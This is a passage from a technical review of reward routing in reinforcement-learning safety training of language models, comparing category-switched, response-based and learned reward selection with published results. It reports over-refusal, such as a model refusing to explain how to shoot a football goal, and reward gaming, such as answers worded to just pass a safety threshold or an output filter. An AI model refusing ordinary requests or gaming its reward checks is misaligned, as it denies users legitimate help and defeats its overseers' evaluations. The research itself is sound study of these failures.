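The sum includes each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. This stops rewards with a large range from dominating the denominator, while the numerator keeps the developer's chosen weights. On four coding tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.5% with this method, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. Before training, the model averaged 47.6%, so GRPO did not improve the average.

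### What carries over to routing?

These methods have little use when each prompt has only one reward source. MO-GRPO's sum then has a single term, which makes it identical to GRPO. GDPO becomes GRPO plus the batch step, which multiplies all advantages by the same factor and so can't change the balance between sources. For instance, if all the advantages are zero in half the groups in a batch, the step makes the remaining advantages about 1.4 times as large, for both helpfulness and safety. CorrGRPO's denominator becomes 1, so it only centres the rewards, and the 90-to-1 mismatch returns. The gains in these experiments therefore aren't evidence that any of the three would improve plain routing. Li and colleagues' result applies more directly because they used one reward model per prompt, but they had no second source to balance.

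The multi-reward findings do apply when a category's reward is itself a sum, as in R1, where the total reward includes the language score. With scores like those in the example, an answer with a safety score of 0.9 and every word in the target language would total 1.90. A perfectly safe answer with 85% of its words in that language would total 1.85, so training would favour the less safe answer. On a helpfulness prompt, where scores differ by several points, the same language difference would hardly matter.

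Standardizing the two rewards separately would not put safety first either. If the other two answers in the group were perfect on both measures, these two answers would get the same advantage. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with a reward for short answers, which their models maximized at the expense of correct maths. Cutting its weight to a half had little effect. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. Combined with GDPO, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a hard maths test from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. On harmful prompts, a routed pipeline could similarly award points for language or style only to answers that pass the safety check.

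## Does switching rewards by category beat using one reward for all prompts?

Switching rewards by category clearly beats scoring every prompt with a safety reward alone. Its advantage over one good general reward model is much less certain, and the most direct test found little difference between the two.

Researchers usually write the switch as a formula with two cases, one for harmful prompts and one for benign ones, but the rewards differ between papers. *Self-ReSET* (2026) gives a reward of 1 or 0. Any safe answer to a harmful prompt earns 1, while an answer to a benign prompt must be safe and not a refusal. *AlphaAlign* (2025) is stricter about harmful prompts, defining the ideal answer as a refusal. *DeShortcut-Align* multiplies its judge's score by a check on the format and quality of the reasoning.

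### What would a fair test hold fixed?

In a fair test, researchers would train copies of one starting model on the same prompts, with the same algorithm, number of steps and reward sources. They would change only the rule that decides which source scores each prompt. They would repeat each run with different random seeds, because runs with identical settings can produce quite different models.

One run per method also isn't enough because it shows only one tradeoff between safety and willingness to answer. Suppose a model trained with switched rewards resists 90% of attacks and answers 80% of harmless prompts, while a model trained with one reward resists 85% and answers 88%. Neither is clearly better, and training on a larger share of harmful prompts might have given the single-reward model the same scores as the other. Researchers can avoid this problem by training models with each method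 at several settings and comparing the curves of safety against willingness to answer.

A fair test also needs a strong single reward as the baseline. A safety classifier is a weak baseline because it doesn't reward helpfulness. A general reward model, or a blend of both sources with well-chosen weights, is a stronger one. Meta's comparison with PPO doesn't settle the question because it changed the judges along with the reward models. OpenAI's rules-only run doesn't settle it either, because both rewards it compared depended on the category.

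### The most direct comparison

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University made this comparison while developing TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), a recipe for models that reason before they answer. Kim and colleagues use this reward:

r(x, y) = f(y) × s(y), if x is harmful

r(x, y) = f(y) × σ(g(x, y)), if x is harmless or ambiguous

Ambiguous prompts are harmless ones that a model is likely to mistake for harmful. The format check f(y) is 1 if the markers that open and close the reasoning appear in the right order, and 0 otherwise. A moderation service computes the safety score s(y) from the answer alone. A general reward model computes g(x, y) from the prompt and the answer, and σ is the sigmoid.

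The researchers lightly fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,600 examples of DeepSeek-R1 reasoning about harmful prompts. They then trained it with GRPO on 2,000 prompts, sampling eight answers to each.

The early runs used only harmful prompts and the safety score, and one of the resulting models refused to explain how to shoot a goal in football. It reasoned that instructions for injuring another player would break its guidelines. When some fine-tuning examples contained empty reasoning, the model learned to skip the reasoning and refuse in one line.

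This failure shows that a safety reward on harmful prompts isn't enough, but not that a pipeline has to switch rewards. Those runs lacked both harmless prompts and a helpfulness reward. A single reward that favours useful answers might also have worked.

Kim and colleagues tested that possibility by also using the general reward model on harmful prompts. They tried this with harmful prompts alone and with an even mix of harmful and harmless ones. They measured safety by attacking each model in four ways with 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench test, and measured willingness to answer with the harmless prompts in XSTest.

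The results lay on nearly the same curve as the split-reward results, which covered a wider range. The researchers describe the curve for the general reward model with mixed prompts as "shifted but equivalent".

Kim and colleagues also make the stronger claim that harmless prompts with a separate helpfulness reward give "a better safety-refusal trade-off", and they recommend separate rewards over a single preference reward. Their curves support only the claim about range. A developer who is happy with a middle setting would gain little from the extra reward source.

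The close result makes sense if the general reward model, like the one NVIDIA trained, already scores refusals higher on harmful prompts and useful answers higher on benign ones. The wider range may arise because the moderation service gives the maximum score to any clearly safe answer, so additional harmful prompts can keep pushing the model toward refusal. The general reward model probably still gives some credit for engaging with the request, which would limit how far the model moves.

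These results come from one small model and one general reward model. Switching could matter much more with a reward model that often scores harmful answers higher, as in OpenAI's work on rules.

### Taking the category out of the reward

The clearest evidence in favour of switching comes from *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*. Its method, Beacon, combines its scores for safety, utility and honesty as follows:

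r(x, y) = F × safety, if x is harmful

r(x, y) = F × min(safety, average of all three scores), if x is benign

F is again a format check. Suppose a needless refusal scores 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for utility and 0.8 for honesty, while a useful answer scores 0.9 on all three. A reward for safety alone would give both answers 0.9. Beacon's reward for benign prompts gives the refusal 0.6 and the useful answer 0.9.

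Beacon also uses the category in a second way. On benign prompts only, it penalizes the model for drifting from its behaviour before safety training. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with and without each of these two measures, leaving the rest of Beacon in place:

| Reward depends on category | Drift penalty on benign prompts | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Maths and science accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
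| No | No | 14.4% | 78.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.8% | 80.0% |
| Yes | No | 6.6% | 79.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.2% | 80.6% |

Each measure alone removes about half of the refusals, and together they remove nearly all. A developer with reliable category labels can therefore get much of the benefit without switching the reward.

The category-dependent reward doesn't seem to have made the model safer. The average safety error is 1.88% for full Beacon and 2.04% without the category-dependent reward, but the 1.88% includes refusals on XSTest and the 2.04% may not. Another run had 14.4% refusals on XSTest, which alone would bring an average over four tests to 3.6%, so its reported error of 2.36% must leave them out. On the three tests with harmful prompts, full Beacon averages 2.10%, almost the same as the 2.04%.

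The paper also doesn't specify which reward replaced the category-dependent one in the comparison. The replacement was probably the safety score on every prompt, because the researchers say their design reduces the over-refusal that a uniform safety objective causes. If so, Beacon beat the weak competitor, and the result is compatible with the near-tie in TARS.

Much of the over-refusal that the switch removes may also come from Beacon itself. After ordinary GRPO training, the same model refused only 2.0% of the XSTest prompts, but it answered 30% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts unsafely. Beacon trains much harder for safety, partly by having the model imitate safe example answers to harmful prompts. Developers who use stronger safety training may have more need for something that keeps the model from refusing harmless prompts.

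A badly designed rule for switching rewards can still do worse than using one reward for all prompts. Ball and Haupt found this with their rule that rewarded blatantly unsafe answers to unsafe prompts.

### Changing the reward for one category

Other experiments still switch rewards by category but change the reward used for one category. They show how much the results depend on the reward within each category, but they can't show whether switching helps.

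Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, ran an unusually well-controlled experiment of this kind. Jev is a commercial judge that returns the probability of a yes-or-no answer instead of writing text. On harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus the probability that the answer was harmful. On borderline and general prompts, the researchers compared two rewards:

r = 1 − p

r = h/4 − p

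Here p is the probability that the answer is a refusal, and h is Jev's expected helpfulness score, from 0 to 4. The prompts, the judge and the 300 training steps stayed the same. The researchers ran everything with two random seeds, and the table gives both results:

| Model and reward on non-harmful prompts | Successful attacks (HarmBench) | Refusals (OR-Bench-Hard) | Win rate against starting model |
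|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 28.7% | 28.7% | – |
| Llama 8B, refusal only | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Llama 8B, refusal and helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Qwen 7B, before training | 24.0% | 17.9% | – |
| Qwen 7B, refusal only | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| Qwen 7B, refusal and helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

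OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The win rate comes from a language-model judge that compared answers to 805 ordinary instructions.

Rewarding the model only for not refusing made its ordinary answers much worse. Adding the helpfulness term raised the win rate by at least 19 percentage points with both models and both seeds, so the effect is unlikely to be chance. A pipeline that uses only a refusal check on benign prompts could therefore do worse than one that uses a plain helpfulness reward model for every prompt.

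Refusal rates varied widely between runs with the same reward. With the helpfulness term, two Qwen runs that differed only in seed refused 70.2% and 26.6% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts. On XSTest, the two Qwen runs differed by 11 points with one reward and 14 with the other, both more than the 6.6-point gap between full Beacon and Beacon without its category-dependent reward.

Beacon's result probably isn't luck, though, because refusal rates were consistently lower in runs with more of its category-dependent measures. Across seven runs with various parts removed, the models refused 1.2% to 1.6% of XSTest prompts with both measures, 6.6% to 7.8% with one and 10.2% to 14.4% with neither. But when a paper compares one routed run with one unrouted run, a ten-point gap in over-refusal could easily be noise.

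The form of the reward on harmful prompts also matters. When Lee and colleagues turned Jev's probability into a pass or a fail, 92% of Llama's groups of answers to harmful prompts had identical scores and so gave no training signal, compared with 70% to 75% when they kept the probability. Attacks then succeeded in 16.3% and 16.7% of cases. So a two-case reward of 0s and 1s, like the one in *Self-ReSET*, could do worse than a single continuous reward for reasons unrelated to switching.

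Zhou and colleagues varied the harmful-prompt reward in more detail for SARA (Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment). Their full reward scores both the reasoning and the final answer:

r = ½ × reasoning safety × earliness + ½ × answer safety

A safety classifier scores the safety of the reasoning and of the answer. Earliness is 1 − k/N, where N is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k is the number before the first one that recognizes the danger and turns away from it. If no sentence does so, earliness is 0. For example, if the third of ten sentences is the first to do so, earliness is 0.8. With a reasoning safety of 0.9 and an answer safety of 1, the reward is then ½ × 0.9 × 0.8 + ½ × 1 = 0.86. If no sentence did so, the reward would be 0.5.

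On benign prompts, a language-model judge gives the final answer a refusal score from 0 to 10, and the reward is 1 minus a tenth of that score. The researchers trained on 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 benign ones that tend to trigger refusals. They tested four versions of the harmful-prompt reward on an 8-billion-parameter model. In the first three columns, an attacker supplied the opening of the reasoning:

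| Reward on harmful prompts | Reasoning recognizes danger | Safe final answers | Reasoning and answer agree | Safe final answers, no supplied opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer safety only | 57.8% | 99.4% | 70.9% | 98.8% |
| Reasoning safety only | 64.2% | 99.4% | 84.4% | 97.4% |
| Earliness only | 71.6% | 93.3% | 81.5% | 87.4% |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 97.4% | 85.3% | 95.4% |

The full reward makes the reasoning more consistent with the answer, but the model gives slightly more unsafe answers than it does with the simplest reward. A developer who shows users only the final answer might prefer to score only that answer. All four versions switch rewards by category, so none of them tests a single reward for all prompts.

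### Why the categories affect each other

The two-case formula separates the rewards by category, but both categories update the same weights and the trained model never sees the labels, so a habit it learns on harmful prompts can carry over to other prompts.

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, the researchers rewarded a particular way of reasoning on harmful prompts and only helpfulness on harmless ones. They report that the rewarded reasoning grew more than they wanted and spread to harmless prompts, where it made answers less helpful. The helpfulness reward wasn't enough to prevent this.

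At that point, the program added a score for the reasoning to a score for the final answer and applied the sum to the whole response. Answers to harmful prompts soon scored near the maximum, so the reasoning score dominated further updates. The researchers fixed the problem by applying each score only to its own part of the response. The reasoning then changed in a controlled way, and helpfulness on harmless prompts no longer suffered.

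Lee and colleagues' experiments suggest that a stricter judge can cause similar spillover. In one version, they sent Jev's uncertain verdicts on harmful prompts to GPT-4o mini and left the reward on all other prompts unchanged. Llama's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 25.6% and 15.7% in the two original runs to 49.7% and 39.3%. In a human-labeled sample, GPT-4o mini flagged 58% of the harmless answers in Jev's uncertain range as harmful. Llama probably learned extra caution from these false alarms and applied it to harmless prompts too. The size of this effect is uncertain because Qwen's refusal rate rose in one run and fell in the other.

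Zhou and colleagues' results support the same conclusion if, as they describe, the reward for benign prompts stayed the same when they changed the reward for harmful ones. With the full SARA reward instead of answer safety alone, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 91% of harmless OR-Bench prompts, up from 67%. On a 14-billion-parameter model, the share fell slightly, from 99.6% to 96.8%.

Spillover can also help. Kim and colleagues found that adding harmless prompts kept the model reasoning at greater length, and they report that this carried over to harmful prompts. In Lee and colleagues' Llama runs, attacks succeeded less often with both seeds, even though the helpfulness term applied only to harmless prompts.

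A developer therefore can't tune the reward for one category and assume behaviour on the others will stay the same. After making the safety judge stricter, for example, the developer should measure over-refusal again, even if the reward on benign prompts hasn't changed. Beacon's drift penalty is a more direct safeguard, because it penalises changes in the model's behaviour on benign prompts but not on harmful ones.

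## Should the choice of reward depend on the prompt, the response or a learned estimate?

Most of the routers described so far pick a reward source before the model has written anything, because the prompt's label decides. A developer can instead read the answer first and let its content decide, or train a router to estimate which source will judge a case most accurately. The three options fail in different places:

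| Case | Choice by prompt | Choice by answer | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, safe refusal | Safety source, which rewards the refusal | Nothing to flag, so the helpfulness source scores it, perhaps badly | Good if the router's training data had similar cases |
| Harmful prompt, unsafe answer | Safety source, which penalizes it | Safety source, if the check catches it | Good if the router's training data had similar cases |
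| Benign-looking prompt, unsafe answer | Helpfulness source, which may miss the problem | Safety source, if the check catches it | Can react only if the router reads the answer |
| Benign prompt, needless refusal | Helpfulness source, which should mark it down | Helpfulness source, which should mark it down | Good if the router's training data had similar cases |

Suppose a user asks for a wedding toast and the model includes an ethnic joke. If the prompt determines the reward, the toast goes to a helpfulness reward model, which may not penalize the joke. A check on the response can catch it, but such a check has more trouble with refusals. Refusing to explain how to build a bomb and refusing to write a toast are both safe responses, so both go to the helpfulness model, and the result depends on how well that model distinguishes justified refusals from needless ones.

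Choosing the reward source by prompt also takes less compute, because only one source has to run, whereas choosing by answer requires a safety check on every answer, including answers to maths problems. When the prompt determines the source, the same source scores every answer in a group.

Alibaba's Qwen team found in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* that existing safety datasets have less consistent policies for labeling prompts than for labeling responses. The team's hypothesis is that some dataset builders allow borderline prompts and trust the model to answer them safely, while others want to block them. A developer who pools prompt labels from both kinds of dataset could route similar requests to different reward sources. Judging the response avoids some of this inconsistency, and Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI based their later safety rewards on that approach.

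### Llama 2's hybrid rule

For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta let both the prompt and the answer decide which reward model's score counted, safety or helpfulness. It tagged the prompts in its dataset that might draw unsafe answers, and the rule was:

R(x, y) = safety score, if x is tagged or the safety score is below 0.15

R(x, y) = helpfulness score, otherwise

The second condition covers harmful prompts that nobody tagged and harmless prompts that get unsafe answers, like the unpleasant wedding toast. On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 threshold had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55. This means 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe answers were above it and would have received their reward from the helpfulness model if the prompt had no tag.

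A higher threshold would catch more unsafe answers, but it would also send more ordinary answers to the safety model, which ranked them poorly. On Meta's helpfulness pairs where human raters had found one answer significantly better, the safety model picked that answer 64.6% of the time, against 80.7% for the helpfulness model. The gap was much smaller on safety pairs with an equally clear preference, where the helpfulness model was right 89.9% of the time and the safety model 94.3%.

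The rule has a less obvious weakness, which shows up when answers to one prompt get their scores from different models. Take a request for bomb-making instructions that Meta failed to tag, with invented scores:

| Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward without tag | Reward with tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Instructions in milder wording | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
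| Refusal | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Without the tag, the second condition applies to the plain instructions and cuts their reward from 0.90 to 0.10. But the refusal still gets the lowest reward, because its excellent safety score routes it to a reward model that rates it as unhelpful. The condition therefore reduces the reward for an unsafe answer but doesn't make refusing the better choice.

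The reward also jumps at the threshold. If the helpfulness score stays at 0.90, raising the safety score from 0.149 to 0.150 lifts the reward from 0.149 to 0.90, and raising it further has no effect. Meta later whitens the scores, which preserves both the order and the gap. For an unhelpful answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05, the same increase in safety lowers the reward from 0.149 to 0.05.

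Training on this reward strongly favors wording that just passes the threshold. Ball and Haupt describe the same danger for models trained to get past an output filter, whose answers collect near the filter's cutoff, where small errors in the filter matter most. Beacon's reward, the minimum of the safety score and the average score, has no sharp cutoff, since a small change in either score changes the reward only slightly.

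Another solution is to make one choice for all the answers to a prompt. *Pragma-VL* (2026), a method for models that take images as well as text, has a judge score every answer for helpfulness and harmlessness, then pick one of five weightings for the whole set. The weightings run from helpfulness alone, through 0.7/0.3, 0.5/0.5 and 0.3/0.7, to harmlessness alone. The judge bases its choice on both the query and the set of answers. For example, it uses the even split only when the query is borderline and the answers present a real dilemma, such as when one is helpful but risky and another is safe but useless. The judge's instructions also give a bare refusal a harmlessness score of 0, which keeps it from getting the top score by default.

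### The prompt-aware test in Boundary Guidance

The experiment that looks most damaging to prompt labels is Ball and Haupt's category-dependent variant of their method, Boundary Guidance. The method normally rewards answers that the safety filter can classify confidently, whichever way the verdict goes. In the variant, a prompt classifier decides which way it should go:

r(x, y) = t(x, y) − 0.5, if the classifier rates x unsafe

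r(x, y) = 0.5 − t(x, y), otherwise

Here t is the filter's estimate of the probability that the answer is unsafe. On a request for bomb-making instructions, a refusal with t = 0.02 gets a reward of −0.48, and a full recipe with t = 0.98 gets +0.48. The plan was for the filter to then block the recipe easily.

GPT-4.1 graded the results after filtering, on scales of 1 to 4 for helpfulness and 0 to 3 for harmfulness. A blocked answer got the lowest score on both.

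| Model | Helpfulness, before and after | Harmfulness, before and after | Blocked answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.13, 1.88 | 0.27, 0.27 | 178, 417 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.72, 2.48 | 0.19, 0.29 | 88, 360 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.63, 2.41 | 0.07, 0.16 | 55, 289 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.77, 2.52 | 0.14, 0.27 | 33, 305 |

The filter blocked far more answers, which contributed to a drop in helpfulness of 0.22 to 0.25 points. It still missed some of the newly explicit answers, and harmfulness rose on three models. In one of the missed answers, the 14B model gave tips for cheating in a maths exam.

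For the three larger models, the rule failed on jailbreak prompts, which accounted for nearly all the lost helpfulness. Scores on those prompts fell by about half a point. On benign prompts, two of these models became about 0.1 points more helpful and the third hardly changed. The smallest model lost 0.62 points on benign prompts, but it lost 1.90 when Ball and Haupt rewarded the filter's confidence without using the prompt label, so the label seems to have helped there.

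So the failure came from rewarding unsafe answers to unsafe prompts. DeepSeek, Meta, and Kim and colleagues instead use prompt labels to reward safe answers to such prompts. Each of Ball and Haupt's results also comes from a single training run. The test is still a good reason not to rely on a filter to compensate for a model that has learned to comply with unsafe prompts.

### Gates and bandits

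Labels and thresholds both require the developer to decide in advance which source to trust. In 2024, several groups tried to learn this from data instead.

*DMoERM* (2024) uses a method close to ordinary routing. A small network trained on category labels sends each input to one of five reward models, which cover text creation, roleplay, objective questions, subjective questions and chitchat, but not safety.

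A gate can also learn without category labels. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a reward model called ArmoRM to rate answers on 19 objectives, such as correctness and safety. A small network then reads the prompt and sets the weights:

R(x, y) = g₁(x)r₁(x, y) + g₂(x)r₂(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x)r₁₉(x, y)

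The gating network learns the weights g, which are never negative and add up to 1, from pairs of better and worse answers, with the rest of the model frozen. The researchers wanted safety to count heavily on prompts that easily trigger unsafe answers and hardly at all on maths. On the safety part of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, ArmoRM got 92.2%, against 87.8% for the reward model it was built from. That earlier model lacked both the gate and ratings on separate objectives, so the gain can't be attributed to the gate alone.

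*Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) shows why a developer can't check such a gate just by looking at which scorers get a high weight on which prompts. A scorer's effect on the ranking of two answers is its weight multiplied by the difference between the scores it gives them. A scorer with a weight of 0.6 that rates the answers only 0.1 apart contributes 0.06. One with a weight of 0.2 that rates them 2 points apart contributes 0.4 and largely decides the result.

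The researchers trained a gated reward model with 20 scorers on Reddit data and selected each scorer's most typical examples in two ways, by highest weight and by largest contribution. The scorer and the full model preferred the same answer on 78% of the examples selected by weight and 93% of those selected by contribution. A high weight on harmful prompts would therefore not prove that a safety scorer distinguishes refusals from harmful instructions.

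Bandit methods learn during training. The name comes from slot machines: a gambler has to find the best machine while paying for every pull, and so must divide the pulls between machines that have done well and machines that might do better. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, treated reward models as the machines. For each batch of prompts, their program picks the reward model k with the highest value of

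c·θₖ + α√(cᵀAₖ⁻¹c)

where c is the average of the prompts' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their content), θₖ holds the weights learned for that reward model, and Aₖ records the kinds of batches it has handled. The first term estimates how well the model will do on this batch. The second is a bonus for reward models with little experience of similar batches, and α sets its size.

The chosen reward model ranks the trained model's answers, and the trained model learns from the ranked pairs by direct preference optimization. No human checks the rankings, so the bandit needs another measure of success. Nguyen and colleagues used the training loss, reasoning that clear and consistent rankings are easier to learn and so leave a lower loss. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, average accuracy on three reasoning tests was 1.45 points higher than with the best single reward model and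 2.67 points higher than with combined scores from all the reward models.

### BayesianRouter

Wu and Lu (2025) found in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* that this bandit often settled on one reward model after a few batches. Their replacement, BayesianRouter, picks a reward model for each pair of answers instead of each batch, and starts with an initial estimate of what each one is good at.

It gets this knowledge from an offline stage. Wu and Lu ran four small reward models on 50,402 labelled pairs of answers and recorded which models preferred the right answer. They then trained a router, built on a language model with only 135 million parameters, to turn the prompt and both answers into a vector h. Each reward model n also gets a vector eₙ, and its predicted ability on that pair is

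sₙ = h·eₙ

The router's main loss uses cases where one reward model was right and another wrong. It is −log σ(s of the right model − s of the wrong one), the Bradley–Terry formula applied to reward models instead of answers. A second loss trains the router to predict separately whether each reward model will be right, so that it also learns from pairs on which all four agree.

The online stage uses Thompson sampling. For each reward model, the router keeps a probability distribution over a weight vector wₙ, initially centred on eₙ. When a new pair arrives, the router samples one vector from each distribution and picks the reward model with the highest h·wₙ. The chosen reward model labels the better answer, the language model trains on that label, and the router updates that reward model's distribution.

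The random draws make the router explore. Suppose its estimate for reward model A is 0.7, give or take 0.05, and its estimate for B is 0.6, give or take 0.2. B's draw will be higher about 31% of the time, so the router will keep trying B. If more data leaves B's estimate at 0.6 but narrows the uncertainty to 0.05, the router will pick B only about 8% of the time.

Wu and Lu trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each method. The first three columns are win rates against the starting model, and the last two are accuracy on school maths and general knowledge:

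| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each test | 61.9 | 56.3 | 64.8 | 74.5 | 57.0 |
| Majority vote of all four | 60.8 | 53.8 | 63.4 | 74.2 | 56.7 |
| Vote weighted by agreement | 61.7 | 56.3 | 63.6 | 74.3 | 56.4 |
| Random choice | 58.4 | 52.5 | 61.2 | 73.5 | 56.1 |
| LASeR | 60.5 | 51.3 | 62.4 | 74.0 | 56.4 |
| Online stage only | 61.0 | 53.8 | 63.2 | 74.4 | 56.6 |
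| Offline stage only | 61.6 | 57.5 | 64.4 | 74.7 | 56.9 |
| BayesianRouter | 63.2 | 58.8 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 57.4 |

BayesianRouter comes first on all five tests and uses one reward model call per pair, compared with four for voting. But it leads the best single model by only 0.4 to 2.5 points, and Wu and Lu give no margins of error. The 2.5-point lead is on MT-Bench, which has only 80 prompts, so it amounts to two prompts. LASeR loses to the best single model on every test, a worse result than the LASeR paper reported. Still, BayesianRouter saves developers from having to guess in advance which single model will do best.

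### Does the router learn the right thing?

The online stage alone improved little on random choice. Wu and Lu replayed 2,939 pairs with known labels to measure how often each method picked a reward model that matched the label. Random choice did so for 84.5% of pairs, the online stage alone for 85.7%, using the best single model every time for 87.7%, the offline stage alone for 87.9%, and the two stages together for 88.2%.

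Part of the problem is how BayesianRouter, like LASeR, measures success. The loss for one pair is −log σ(m), where m is positive if the trained model has already shifted toward the answer that the reward model prefers and negative if it has shifted toward the other answer. For a shift of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the reward model's preference matches the shift and 1.31 if it doesn't. Other things being equal, the bandit therefore favours reward models whose preferences match what the trained model has already learned.

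This is tolerable when the trained model is usually right. Wu and Lu also tried comparing the chosen reward model's loss on each pair with the average loss of all four models on that pair, and the online stage's accuracy rose to 87.7%. So the loss is informative, but much of that information disappears when the router compares easy pairs with hard ones. However, this version has to run every reward model on every pair, which defeats the purpose of routing.

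The same tendency could be dangerous on harmful prompts. If the trained model has started to answer requests that it should refuse, a reward model that ranks the harmful answer first will produce a lower loss than a safety reward model that ranks it lower, so the bandit will use the safety model less. This prediction follows from the formula and neither paper tests it, but I would not use a bandit of this kind on harmful prompts without a fixed rule that overrides it.

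### Have learned routers been tested on safety?

They have, but mostly as judges of finished answers. RewardBench 2 has a safety category, and Wu and Lu report how often the offline stage picked a reward model that preferred the right answer. They kept only pairs that at least one of the four could get right:

| Method | Familiar data (HelpSteer3) | New data (RewardBench 2) | Safety part of RewardBench 2 |
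|---|---|---|---|
| GRM Llama 3B | 81.4 | 87.7 | 96.0 |
| GRM Gemma 2B | 79.5 | 85.9 | 97.6 |
| Majority vote | 83.2 | 85.6 | 96.5 |
| Random choice | 79.8 | 84.5 | 92.8 |
| Offline router | 90.3 | 87.9 | 96.2 |

The router beats the best single model by nearly nine points on data like its training set. On new data, its lead shrinks to 0.3 points, and on safety it does slightly worse than the small Gemma model alone.

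Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, got a similar result with a very different router, a language-model agent that reads the prompt, the answer and a reference answer, then picks a reward tool from a library. If no tool suits, the agent can download a reward model from the internet or write a checking program. In a test on 400 RewardBench 2 prompts, the agent chose among 50 reward models using their descriptions. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, the chosen models passed 90.4% of the prompts, against 87.2% for the best single model. On safety, however, the chosen models passed 96.2%, against 97.1% for the best single model.

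That gap is probably a single prompt, since the percentages fit a safety set of 104. Feng and colleagues calculate that a perfect router would also have scored 97.1% on safety, so the best single model had already passed every prompt that any of the 50 could pass. In maths, by contrast, the best single model scored 60% and a perfect router would have scored 77%. Choosing among reward models helps when they have different strengths, but one good model was enough for this test's safety prompts. Real harmful and borderline prompts may well be harder than these.

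This work doesn't show how a model trained with a learned router would behave. Wu and Lu trained on instruction-following and reasoning, Nguyen and colleagues on reasoning and real users' instructions, and Feng and colleagues on maths, code, translation and chat. None of them reports violation or over-refusal rates for the trained models.

Feng and colleagues compared their agent with rewards that people had assigned to each task, which is ordinary routing by category. Averaged over all tests, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.2 with the agent and 44.4 with the hand-assigned rewards, and a Llama model scored 41.7 and 33.6. Part of the gain came from stricter checks that the agent wrote, such as extra test cases for code, rather than from its choice of rewards. A developer could add such checks to a hand-built router too.

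*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) comes closest to learned selection on safety data, but it selects criteria for training a reward model rather than choosing which reward model should score each prompt. It started with 400 safety rules written by GPT-4 and kept the 100 that overlapped least. It then trained a model, the Rule Adapter, to pick the five rules that matter most for comparing two answers to a prompt. The training prompts were about 5,000 real user requests, chosen with a focus on safety. Like BayesianRouter, the Rule Adapter bases its choice on both answers, so it could apply a rule about slurs to the wedding toast.

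## What happens when the prompt classifier is wrong?

A wrong label sends a prompt to the wrong reward source, and the damage depends on which category was mistaken for which. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the classifier marks the question as harmful. A safety reward then scores the answers and does not penalize refusals. If it gives full marks to both refusals and useful answers, the model learns little about whether to refuse. If it rewards only refusals, the model learns to refuse the question.

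Suppose someone asks how to fill a room with the same gas, and the classifier marks the request as benign. A helpfulness reward scores the answers and may well rate clear instructions above a refusal. Training then makes the model more likely to give such instructions.

### How many wrong labels does it take?

One wrong label rarely matters, because correct labels on similar prompts push the other way. Take a set of harmless prompts that the trained model can't tell apart. A share q goes to the safety reward, where refusing scores 1 and complying scores c. The rest goes to the helpfulness reward, where complying scores d more than refusing. Averaged over the whole set, refusing beats complying when

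q(1 − c) > (1 − q)d, or q > d / (1 − c + d)

The table uses d = 0.5:

| Safety reward for complying (c) | Refusal wins when q is above |
|---|---|
| 0, because the reward pays only for refusing | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 |
| 1 | never |

Suppose the classifier mistakenly sends a share m of harmful prompts to the helpfulness reward, which scores complying d higher than refusing. The safety reward gives 1 for refusing and c for complying. Complying then earns more reward on average than refusing when md > (1 − m)(1 − c). With c = 0 and d = 0.5, that happens when m is above two thirds. Some general reward models score refusals higher on harmful prompts, which makes d negative, and complying then never earns more, however many prompts are misrouted.

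The formula assumes that the model has only two possible answers, that every prompt counts equally, and that the two rewards share a scale. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group, so the size of the gaps no longer matters and both thresholds move to roughly one half, unless one of the gaps is zero or negative.

The model must also produce both kinds of answer, or there is nothing to compare. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* gives the probability that a group of G answers contains both safe and unsafe ones as 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the chance that a single answer is safe. The same formula applies to refusing and complying. If the model refuses a type of harmless question 2% of the time, only 15% of its groups of eight contain a refusal. Wrong labels can therefore strengthen a habit the model already shows occasionally, but they can't easily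 create a new one.

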